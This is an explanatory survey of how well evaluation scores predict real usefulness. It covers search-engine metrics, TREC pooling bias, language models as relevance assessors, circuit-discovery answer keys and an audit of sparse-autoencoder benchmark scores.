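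### Why these tests detect small differences

In the task experiments, people searched some topics with one engine and different topics with the other, because anyone repeating a search would remember what they had found the first time. Any difference between the engines was therefore mixed up with differences between topics and people. In a side-by-side or interleaved test, the same person responds to both engines on the same query at the same moment, so most of those differences cancel out.

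People also cannot compensate for the worse engine in these tests. Workers who compare two fixed lists cannot try another query. Users of an interleaved list can read more carefully, but this helps both engines because their results are mixed together. Sanderson and colleagues describe an earlier side-by-side study in which people clearly preferred Google's top ten results to those ranked 21 to 30. Smith and Kantor's searchers had even worse results but did not find significantly fewer good sources. People can evidently notice that results are worse and still find good sources with them.

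Interleaving also benefits from being run on many searches. The method with the largest advantage in nDCG won only 51.4% of the searches that counted. With the 144 searches that Hersh and colleagues' 24 people completed, interleaving would pick the right winner between two methods this close only a little over 60% of the time. It would need roughly 10,000 searches to detect the difference reliably, so a small laboratory study would probably miss it even with a paired design.

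The disadvantage of these tests is that they measure preference rather than task success. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that their method "says nothing about whether users are more satisfied with their search" or better at achieving what they set out to do. A win in an interleaved search doesn't show how much the user gained either, and people click after seeing only a title and a short extract.

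Another explanation for the agreement is that people who choose which of two lists better fits a written description are doing nearly the same job as the assessors whose judgments produce the relevance scores, so the two should usually agree. Side-by-side results are therefore good evidence that relevance scores reflect what people think of a list, but much weaker evidence that a better list helps them finish a task.

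### Metrics as models of a reader

For the pair of ranking methods with the largest gap, nDCG differed on 82% of queries, but only 40% of searches included a click on a result that the two methods ranked differently. Many people click the first result and leave, so changes further down don't affect them. Whether a change in ranking matters depends on how far down people read, and every metric contains an assumption about this.

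Robertson (2008), in *A new interpretation of average precision*, worked out the assumption behind AP. In his model, each reader goes down the list until they reach a relevant document that satisfies them, then stops. If readers are equally likely to stop at any of the relevant documents in the collection, the mean precision at their stopping points equals AP. A reader who needs a document that the system missed counts as zero. In the earlier example with relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 5, a third of readers stop at each, which gives the same 0.756.

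Robertson calls this model "grossly" simple and points out that people are probably much more likely to stop after a few relevant documents than after many. If everyone stops at the first relevant document, the same calculation gives reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by that document's rank.

Moffat and Zobel proposed a different reader in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2008). They objected that AP depends on recall, which users cannot judge because they don't know what the system missed. Their reader always looks at the first result, and after each result goes on to the next with a fixed probability p. The score is

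(1 − p) × Σ rᵢ pⁱ⁻¹

where rᵢ is 1 if the document at rank i is relevant and 0 otherwise. For the same example list, an impatient reader with p = 0.5 gives a score of 0.656 and a more patient one with p = 0.8 gives 0.410. The formula never uses the number of relevant documents in the collection.

Robertson answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that AP doesn't require readers to know this number. It only requires people to read more, on average, about topics with more relevant documents, which could happen if topics that many people write about are also more complicated. This is plausible, but someone would have to check whether people behave this way. Rank-biased precision also makes a questionable assumption, that readers are just as likely to stop after a useless document as after a perfect one.

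Which system scores higher can depend on the kind of reader a metric assumes. *A comparison of evaluation measures given how users perform on search tasks* divides metrics into those that reward a few good results at the top and those that summarise the whole list. The relative performance of systems in one TREC task differed significantly between the two groups of metrics.

### Which metrics track satisfaction

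Researchers can also ask people how satisfied they are. In *The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction*, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough (2007) had 26 people search Google for four topics each, grade the first ten pages returned by their best query, and rate their satisfaction with the results. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with satisfaction. Cumulative gain is the sum of the grades, and discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is nDCG without the final division.

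| Metric | Satisfaction with accuracy | Satisfaction with coverage | Satisfaction with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative gain | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| DCG | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| nDCG | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

This seems to contradict the studies from 2010, in which nDCG was among the best metrics. The difference probably comes from how the researchers calculated it. They divided each list's total by the highest total possible from rearranging the same ten pages. Ten mediocre pages therefore score a perfect 1, as do ten excellent pages, or one relevant page followed by nine useless ones. Calculated this way, nDCG only measures whether the pages are in the right order, but the searchers mostly cared how good the pages were.

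In the 2010 studies, the divisor came from an answer key that was the same for both lists. Dividing both scores by the same number doesn't change which list scores higher on a query, so nDCG and DCG give the same result. The findings therefore conflict much less than they appear to, although readers have to check which divisor a paper used for nDCG.

The high correlations in the 2007 study are probably somewhat inflated, because the same people graded the pages and rated their own satisfaction. Other evidence is mixed. Radlinski and Craswell cite a study in which a DCG-style score for the top three results correlated with satisfaction, but the satisfaction ratings were judges' estimates, not searchers' own reports. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 1977 survey in which 18% of about 900 users of a medical database seemed dissatisfied even though they had retrieved many relevant documents.

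### When a language model reads the results

Search results now often go to a language model that reads them and writes an answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes validation easier because researchers can run thousands of searches without recruiting anyone, but the metric now has to represent a language model reading the results instead of a person.

*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi, 2024), an early study, found only weak agreement between scores based on human relevance labels and the quality of a model's output, with Kendall's taus of about 0.01 to 0.22. Tau rose to between 0.30 and 0.64 when the labels came from testing how well the model did with each document alone. But making these labels requires the correct answers, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The study also used a tiny model, with 60 million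 parameters, and crude human labels that counted every passage of a relevant article as relevant.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, used a larger model, Llama-3-8B, and also found only a small positive correlation between a query's nDCG and how much retrieval improved its answer. The correlation shrank as they gave the model more documents. Averaged over 6,980 queries, however, the better search method produced better answers. Five passages from a modern neural ranker improved answers by 9.4% over no search, compared with 6.2% for five passages from an older word-matching method. Tian and colleagues measured an answer's quality by its similarity to a relevant passage, which is itself a proxy.

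So a relevance score can be a poor guide to a single answer and still help someone choose a search engine. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) show this more clearly in *Beyond Relevance*. They combined 15 search set-ups with four report-writing programs and counted how many of the expected facts each report contained. On 19 complex requests, the correlation between relevance-based nDCG and this count was between −0.02 and 0.14 for individual requests. When they averaged over requests and compared the 15 set-ups, the correlation was 0.85 for the simplest program.

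Samuel and colleagues recommend metrics that reward covering different facts, because a model gains little from reading the same fact twice. One such metric, a variant of nDCG, had correlations of 0.26 to 0.56 on individual requests. Ordinary nDCG did almost as well on short questions, which a single good document can often answer.

Passage order also affects language models less than it affects people. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models different sets of five passages for the same question and ranked the sets by how well the model answered. The rank correlation between this ranking and nDCG's ranged from 0.24 to 0.75 across the six models and five datasets. Precision, which ignores order, correlated more strongly than nDCG in all 30 combinations, although it was the worst metric in Sanderson and colleagues'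 comparison, where the readers were people.

Irrelevant passages also harm a model's accuracy more than most metrics reflect. Trappolini and colleagues put one relevant passage among four irrelevant ones and varied how misleading the irrelevant ones were. The models' accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the more misleading passages, though standard metrics give both sets the same score. A metric that subtracts points for misleading passages correlated with accuracy more strongly than nDCG did in every combination. However, some of the correlation for every metric is built in, because half of the sets had no relevant passage and the researchers never counted an answer to those as correct.

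Retrieved information can also get lost before the model reads it, because programs often trim the results to fit a length limit. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, on a set of questions that require several documents, the share of needed documents in the top five results explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer quality. Also accounting for whether the answer survived trimming raised this to 25.7%. Even when the search had found everything needed, trimming removed the answer 27% of the time.

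Newer systems can search repeatedly, which lets them compensate for poor results as people do. One program that Samuel and colleagues tested looks for gaps in what it has read and searches again. For this program, the correlation between relevance-based nDCG and the facts covered fell to 0.23 across the 15 set-ups. With the weakest search set-up, it covered 49% of the expected facts, compared with 45% for the simplest program. But averaged over all set-ups, it covered slightly less (54% against 56%), so the extra searching seems to have helped mainly when the results were poor.

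*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested six such systems with the same search engine on 830 difficult questions. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 74%. It had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant documents that a system found in its first 25 searches, though this is based on only six systems. The least accurate system typically searched 33 times per question, compared with 14 for the most accurate.

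This correlation does not validate offline scores for search engines, because every system used the same engine and the differences in their results came from how well they wrote their queries. The systems also often failed after a successful search, with 36% to 52% of each system's wrong or missing answers coming after a search had returned a document sufficient to work out the answer. To test whether a search engine's score predicts its value to these systems, researchers have to change the engine and keep the system the same. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this by scoring each engine both on an ordinary ranked list and inside the same question-answering system.

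## What happens when the answer key is incomplete?

Most documents in a large test collection have no relevance judgment, so a search system gets no credit for finding the relevant ones among them. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem when they grade a new method against the findings of an older one.

### How pooling can reverse a ranking

*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how TREC's pooling worked in 1999 for TREC-8, a collection of 50 topics and about 525,000 documents, mostly news articles.

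1. Research groups ran their systems on all the topics and sent in ranked lists of documents. That year, 41 groups submitted 129 runs.
2. The organisers picked 71 of the runs. For each topic, they took the top 100 documents from each of these runs and merged them into a pool, keeping one copy of each document.
3. Assessors read everything in the pool and marked each document as relevant or not.
4. The scoring program treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

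The 71 lists for a topic could have contained up to 7,100 different documents, but they overlapped so much that the average pool had about 1,700. The assessors still made 86,830 judgments, which cover only about one in 300 possible topic-document pairs.

Pooling works if a varied set of good systems together finds nearly all the relevant documents, but a later system may find some that they all missed. Suppose assessors know of three relevant documents for a topic. An old system ranks them 1st, 2nd and 4th, and a new system ranks them 1st, 3rd and 5th. The new system also ranks a fourth relevant document 2nd, but no system in the pool retrieved it, so nobody judged it.

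| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| AP without a judgment for the fourth document | (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.917 | (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.756 |
| AP after an assessor judges it relevant | (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4 = 0.688 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5)/4 = 0.95 |

The old system missed the fourth document, which now counts in the divisor, so its score falls. The new system gains credit at rank 2, and its precision at the later relevant documents also rises. A team that relied on the incomplete key would have kept the worse system.

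Missing judgments cause a reversal like this only if they affect some systems more than others. If the old system had also retrieved an unjudged relevant document at rank 3, both scores would have been too low, but their order would have been right. Voorhees therefore argues in the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that bias is much worse than incompleteness, and that a small, fair set of judgments is always better than a larger one that may be biased.

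### Leaving out each group's finds

In *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) tested TREC's collections for this bias. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) explain in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that his test needs no new judgments. A researcher takes a run that contributed to the pool and scores it with the full key. They then delete from the key every relevant document that only this run contributed, and score the run again. The drop in score is an estimate of how much the run would have lost if it had been submitted after the judging ended.

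Zobel found average changes of 0.5% for one TREC collection and 2.2% for another. Runs from the same research group are often nearly identical, so later researchers made the test stricter by deleting everything that only the run's group had contributed. The average change for TREC-8 was then 0.8%. Scores change by about as much when a different assessor judges the documents, so TREC researchers considered these collections safe to reuse. They were more cautious about two collections for searching across languages, where the average change was 6% to 8%.

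Zobel also concluded that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, so the systems' true recall was lower than it seemed. The comparisons between systems still looked reliable. Voorhees explains that the missing documents were concentrated in certain topics but spread roughly evenly across systems.

### Larger collections

In 2005, TREC built a collection of about a million news articles, using 50 topics from an older collection half the size. The pools contained the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. One of these runs came from Chris Buckley. Unusually, he built each query from the 250 most frequent words in documents that assessors had found relevant to the same topic in the older collection, rather than from the topic's wording.

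His run scored only slightly above the median, but it contributed 2,750 documents to the pools, and about 405 of them were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. This was the highest proportion in the history of TREC's main collections. Without these documents in the answer key, the run's MAP would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. One other run would have lost 12%, and the rest 8% or less.

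Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the words in the topics' titles. Most search systems sensibly give high ranks to documents that contain these words. But a larger collection has more such documents, and eventually they fill the pool and leave out relevant documents that use different words. For the same 50 topics, a title word appeared on average in about 59% of the known relevant documents in the older collection and 72% in the newer one, with an increase for 48 of the topics. Among the relevant documents that only Buckley's run had found, the average was 53%.

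The leave-out test revealed this problem only because one participant had done something different. TREC also built a collection of 25 million web pages that year, and the average change in the test was 3.9%, which didn't look alarming. However, a title word appeared on average in about 90% of the known relevant pages. Most runs had used only the title as their query, so removing the pages one group had found left plenty of similar pages from the other groups. Buckley and colleagues consider the collection fine for comparing systems that emphasise title words. Other systems would retrieve mostly unjudged pages, many of them probably relevant.

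Researchers need evidence from outside the participants' own runs to detect a bias that all the participants share. For a collection of 250,000 web pages, Buckley and colleagues built another run from words in known relevant documents and had an assessor judge its first 15 unjudged pages for each topic. The assessor found less than one new relevant page per topic on average, which suggests that the answer key for this smaller collection had few gaps.

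The number of participants also matters more in large collections. Rahman, Kutlu and Lease (2020), in *Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval*, rebuilt the keys of old TREC collections as if fewer groups had taken part. They measured how many groups were needed for the new ranking of all runs to reach 0.9 agreement with the official one, on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top. In two collections of about half a million documents, 8 or 9 of the roughly 40 groups were enough. With 52 million web pages, 12 of 13 groups were needed in one year and 8 of 9 in the next. Collection size may not explain all of the difference, because the web pools included at most 25 documents per run, compared with 100 in the older collections.

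An organiser with few participants can partly compensate by judging more documents from each run. In another collection of half a million documents, pools of 20 documents per run needed seven groups to reach the same agreement, while pools of 80 needed only three. Rahman and colleagues also found that keys built without manual runs needed many more groups. In a manual run, a person helps with the search, for example by rewriting queries after reading some results, and finds relevant documents that automatic systems miss.

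### Old keys and newer search engines

Neural search engines can match a document to a query even if the two share few words. Some researchers therefore expected them to find many relevant documents that the systems of 1999 had missed, which would make TREC-8 unfair to them. Voorhees and colleagues tested this with three neural systems and two word-matching systems. They pooled the top 50 documents from these five runs and from 52 runs from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pools. TREC assessors then judged the 3,842 documents that had not been judged before.

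Only 158 of these documents (4%) were relevant, and 18 of the 50 topics had none. The researchers ranked all 134 runs by MAP, first with the original key and then with the new judgments added. The two rankings had a tau of 0.993, and no neural system moved by more than one place.

This is good evidence that a key can last for decades if it comes from deep pools and varied systems, including some in which people helped with the search. But the neural systems were not especially strong on these topics. The best of them ranked 52nd under the original key, just behind a word-matching system that automatically adds terms to the query. Voorhees and colleagues trained them on web searches rather than news articles, which they acknowledge as a weakness of the design. A system far better than those in the original pools would be a harder test, because it could find more of what the others missed.

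Newer test collections are not necessarily safer. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST discourages researchers from using a collection TREC built in 2021, because the number of documents had grown so much that it biased pooling.

### Assessors who disagree

Assessors also disagree about documents they have read, though this hardly affects the ranking of systems. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested this with three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics. She measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents both assessors consider relevant divided by the number at least one of them does. The original assessors' judgments had overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 with the two alternative sets.

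The true agreement was probably lower. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that the alternative assessors saw about 91% of the documents originally marked relevant but only 14% of those marked irrelevant, so they had fewer chances to accept a document that the original assessor had rejected. Adjusted for this, the overlaps are about 0.30 and 0.35. Yet the system rankings from different sets of judgments had a mean tau of 0.938, which means they ordered about 97% of system pairs the same way.

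Disagreement does little harm to a ranking as long as it affects all systems about equally. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, and differences on individual topics tend to even out over 48 topics. The same 2012 paper mentions two exceptions. In simulations, assessors who accepted too many documents made the ranking unstable, but those who accepted too few did not. And in a TREC task on legal documents, correcting the assessors' errors changed the relative scores considerably. Those runs involved a lot of human work, so their results depended partly on whether the people who produced them shared the assessors' idea of relevance.

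Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on a popular collection from 2019, in which assessors had used four grades of relevance. Its 43 short queries had no description of what the searcher wanted. One query in the pilot study, "dog day afternoon meaning", could refer to the phrase or to a film of that name. Eight search researchers re-judged the collection, with two assigned to each query. Agreement on the four grades was low, but the system rankings from the new and original judgments still had a tau of about 0.88 to 0.90.

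The systems that changed position most under the new judgments either use a large language model or were trained on the rankings of one. Some fell, such as GPT-4o when it reordered the results of a word-matching engine. Others often rose, including RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to imitate larger ones. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of choosing and training models with this collection have tuned some of them to the original assessors' opinions. The mixed pattern makes this hard to establish, and they attribute GPT-4o's fall mostly to its sensitivity to the order in which it receives the documents.

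Parry and colleagues' other finding is easier to interpret. They treated the new judgments as a search engine's ranking and scored them with the original key. People who had read the documents got an nDCG of about 0.81 for the top ten results, while the best published systems score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored 0.90 would agree with the original assessors more than other careful readers do, so it might have learned those assessors' particular tastes rather than become better at searching. They describe a collection with this problem as expired, which is different from being incomplete. All the documents they re-judged came from the original pool, so the experiment could not show whether relevant documents were missing from it.

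### Language models as assessors

If a language model could judge documents as well as people do, organisers could judge far more of each collection and leave fewer gaps. They would also save the weeks that a team of contractors spends on a typical TREC task. Soboroff quotes a team that tried this for a major commercial search engine. They found the model more accurate, much faster and many times cheaper than the people who normally label results.

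Soboroff nevertheless opposes using a model to write the key. He points out that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task that a search engine performs. If a model did it best, a team could use that model as the search engine. Scoring other systems against its judgments then measures how closely they match it. A system gets a perfect score only by ranking the documents that the model labels relevant above all the others. It loses points for correcting the model's errors, so a better model will score below the old one.

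Soboroff acknowledges that human judgments also impose this ceiling. He accepts it in their case because the aim has been to build systems that understand documents as well as people do. But if a system became better than the assessors, researchers could not detect that with the assessors' answer key either.

The argument is strongest for systems that make the same errors as the answer key. Suppose a model writes the key and labels 80% of the documents correctly. The table shows how often four systems would agree with the key if each made a yes-or-no decision about every document.

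| System | Correct decisions | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same model as the key | 80% | 100% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 80% |
| Makes errors unrelated to those of the key | 90% | 74% |
| Makes errors unrelated to those of the key | 80% | 68% |

(For the last row, the system and the key are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time.) Scoring against the key ranks the bottom three systems correctly, even though two of them are better than the key. So a ceiling on the score does not by itself make the ranking wrong. The error is at the top, where a copy of the key beats a perfect system. This is a serious problem in practice, because search teams now use the most capable language models as components of their engines, and an organiser would want to use the same models as assessors.

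A model's errors may also follow a pattern that many systems share. Soboroff cites a study in which language models wrongly judged passages containing query words to be relevant. An answer key written by such a model could therefore favour documents that contain the title words, as the 2005 pools did.

Soboroff makes an exception for a model that has more information about the right answers than the systems it evaluates, such as human judgments of some documents for the same queries. MacAvaney and Soldaini (2023) tested a version of this in *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation*. They kept only one known relevant passage for each query and used a language model to predict whether each unjudged passage was as relevant as that one. They did not test models that judge relevance without such an example, because these "would clearly favor systems that use them for ranking".

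The test used 37 runs from TREC's 2019 task. The metric was a version of DCG for the top ten results. When only the one passage per query counted as relevant, the ranking of the runs had a tau of −0.20 with the official ranking, meaning the two rankings disagreed on more pairs of runs than they agreed on. When the model filled the gaps in the answer key, tau rose to 0.90. In the 2020 and 2021 tasks, it rose from about 0.4 to 0.91.

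The model's individual judgments were much weaker. It missed many relevant passages, and MacAvaney and Soldaini advise against using it to estimate recall. As with human assessors, unreliable judgments could still produce a reliable ranking. But the runs date from 2019 to 2021, before large chat models were common in search engines, so the results don't show how well the method would rank systems built on the same model as the assessor.

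### Circuits that researchers found by hand

Some interpretability benchmarks also use an answer key that came from an earlier method. A circuit is a set of components in a model, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. Kevin Wang and colleagues described one of the best-known circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

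The team studied the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. They replaced the activity of particular heads with activity from other sentences and measured how much the model's tendency to predict "Mary" over "John" changed. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

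This took a great deal of skilled work, so other researchers tried to automate it. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the model as a network of connections, each of which carries one component's output to a later component.
2. Start near the model's output. Replace what a connection carries with what it would carry for a different prompt, such as one with other names.
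3. If the model's output barely changes, delete the connection. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Work back towards the input. The connections that remain are the circuit.

To test ACDC on GPT-2 Small, the researchers treated circuits that people had found by hand as the right answer. They counted a connection that ACDC kept as correct if it was in the hand-found circuit and as a false positive if it was not. On a task that involves predicting a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of them in the hand-found circuit.

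This shows that the algorithm can recover what people found, but the score counts any further discovery as an error. Suppose a circuit really has 12 connections and the people who studied it found 10. A method that returns the same 10 has a precision of 100%, while a method that returns all 12 has a precision of 83%. The better method scores lower, just as the new search engine did for returning an unjudged document.

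Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that their own checks suggested gaps in the answer key for indirect object identification. On its own, the circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's margin in favour of the right name, so some of the behaviour came from elsewhere. The team also found backup heads, which do the copying when the usual heads are disabled. They included these in the circuit, but a method that looks only for what the intact model uses could reasonably leave them out. It would then lose marks for defining the circuit differently, much as a search engine can lose marks because an assessor interprets a query differently.

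In pooling terms, this key comes from a single participating group. The group used the same basic technique as ACDC, replacing some of a model's activity and observing the output. A high score may therefore partly reflect shared blind spots. Soboroff raises the same objection to using a model to grade systems like itself.

A circuit that matches the key may also fail to explain the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared two fast methods for finding circuits. Both produced circuits that shared most of their components with those from earlier work, but one method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour less well. The researchers concluded that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's output.

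Measuring faithfulness doesn't require an answer key, but it has its own validity problem because the score depends on what researchers do with the rest of the model while they test the circuit. They can set the other components to zero, to their average activity or to their activity on another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small differences in this method can change the scores considerably.

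### Models with built-in circuits

Another solution is to build a model whose circuit researchers know from the start. *Tracr* (2023), by Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind, presents a tool for this. A researcher writes a short program, for example to sort a list or count how often each word occurs, and Tracr translates it into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each step of the program has a known place in the network, so the key is complete. Conmy and colleagues included two Tracr models in their tests of ACDC.

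These models are less realistic than trained ones because their weights don't come from training. Most of the weights are zero, and each variable has its own place in the model's internal activity, whereas trained models seem to pack many features into the same numbers. A method might do well on a model like this and fail on a trained one. The reverse is also possible, since a method that relies on the statistics of ordinary training could do badly on weights produced another way.

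InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, is a compromise. Its models are trained, but the training pushes them towards a chosen circuit. In each training step, the researchers run the model on two inputs and copy one component's activity from one run into the other. They make the corresponding swap in the program the circuit is meant to carry out, and penalise the model if the outputs differ. They also penalise it if a swap outside the circuit changes its output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary models, and the researchers still know which components matter. One of the models performs a version of indirect object identification.

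InterpBench is still easier than the real problem in at least one respect. Its training discourages anything outside the circuit from affecting the answer, but nothing did this for GPT-2 Small, which has backup heads and spreads some of the work over other components. The tasks are also mostly small algorithms. A poor result on these models is therefore strong evidence against a method, while a good result is weaker evidence that the method works on a large language model. The same applies to SynthSAEBench, which tests sparse autoencoders on artificial features, and to planted behaviours.

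### A leave-one-method-out test for circuits

Researchers who want to keep using natural models could borrow Zobel's test. None of the circuit studies described above used it, so what follows is a proposal.

1. Choose several methods that find circuits in different ways, and include careful work by hand, since manual runs contributed so much to TREC's pools. Run them all on the same model and task.
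2. Pool the connections that each method ranks as most important.
3. Judge every connection in the pool with an experiment that doesn't depend on which method found it. For example, researchers could disable the connection on new prompts, using several kinds of replacement activity.
4. Score each method with the full key. Then delete the connections that only this method contributed, and score it again.
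5. Compare the drop with the change from simply using a different set of prompts.

If a method loses much more than this, the key is probably unfair to new methods of the same kind. The researchers should also repeat the test leaving out whole families of methods. ACDC and its faster approximations probably find many of the same connections, so deleting the connections that only one of them found would change little. TREC had the same problem when one group submitted several runs.

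Even this would miss a bias that every method shares, just as the leave-out test missed one for the web pages of 2005. Models with built-in circuits, such as those in InterpBench, could help detect such a bias. Researchers could build a pooled key for one of these models in the same way and check how much of the known circuit it contains. If the key missed a type of connection, they would have reason to distrust pooling on natural models too.

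The judging would need no human readers, unlike TREC's. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections to judge, and a computer can disable each in turn, so a complete key for single connections is feasible. But some components, such as backup heads, matter only when another is disabled. There are about 512 million pairs of connections, and far more combinations of three, so researchers would still need pooling to decide which combinations to test. Larger models have many more connections, which makes the choice of what to judge more important.

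## Do benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders predict their usefulness?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a standard benchmark, but a high score on it is weak evidence that an SAE will be useful. Some of its scores are unreliable. The popular automated interpretability score only weakly predicts how well an SAE can steer a model, and it can be almost as high for a model with random weights as for a trained one. Simpler methods have usually outperformed SAEs at detecting and steering known concepts.

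### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, brought together eight scores and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its internal activity |
| Automated interpretability | how well a language model can use a written description to predict where a feature fires |
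| Sparse probing | how well one or a few features identify a concept, such as a profession |
| Absorption | how often a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over, as in the "elephant" example |
| RAVEL | whether changing features can alter one fact (the country Paris is in) but not others (the language people speak there) |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact |
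| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether deleting the features for one class harms the classifier for that class and no others |

Before this, researchers had mostly compared SAEs on how accurately they reconstruct a model's activity with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues found that this comparison can mislead. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores, although they reconstructed activity less accurately than some other designs. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activity from a small set of features alone, from a larger set that includes the first, and so on, which encourages it to keep general concepts as well as specific ones.

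Most of the newer scores are still proxies, though. To calculate SCR, for example, researchers train a probe on biographies in which profession and gender always go together, so the probe partly learns gender. They then delete the SAE features most strongly associated with gender and measure how much of the probe's lost accuracy returns on balanced data. A high score suggests that the SAE represents gender in a few features, but it doesn't show whether the same SAE would help with a different task.

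### Chanin's audit

Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, later audited five of its original scores, along with sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

The table gives the results of his five repeat runs on one SAE. The last column shows how much two SAEs' scores must differ, if each is scored once, for a researcher to be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise.

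| Score | Average | Variation between runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | 0.025 | 39% | 0.04 |

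For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

Next, Chanin compared the scores with ground truth, using artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The data has 16,384 true features in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 active at a time. Many are arranged in hierarchies, so a specific feature ("golden retriever") can fire only when its parent ("dog") does. The SAEs can hold only 4,096 features, because real SAEs are probably also too small to hold everything a language model represents. Since the true features are known, researchers can measure directly how closely an SAE's directions match them and whether its features fire at the right times.

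Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and built artificial versions of three of the scores. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each score and how well the SAEs' directions matched the true ones.

| Score | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
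| SCR (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, although its scores differ little between good SAEs. With 16 features, almost every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99, while their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP scores had no relationship with the ground truth at the standard setting of 10.

SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting, which also deletes 10 features. But when Chanin scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When he deleted 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. At the standard setting, the correlation between SCR score and SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often or how strongly the artificial features fire. Some of that spread is probably noise, because he generated the tasks for each variant only once.

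In the third test, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. Even at the standard setting, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs.

He then trained four slightly different versions of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measurements differed between the versions by clearly more than chance. Four of these measure reconstruction, two come from sae-probes and one from RAVEL. For SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different version scored best in each of the three repeats. This is a serious problem because the field improves its tools through small changes.

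Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable score he tested. The Matryoshka design still looks good without SCR and TPP, since it also led on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other measurement, but its rankings can be consistent and still wrong. On the artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a design called Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. When they represented the features in fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while the match got worse.

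### How far to trust the audit

The artificial data may differ from real models in ways that matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are related. They argue that their data is realistic partly because it reproduces patterns seen on SAEBench, such as the success of Matryoshka SAEs, so using it to judge SAEBench is a little circular.

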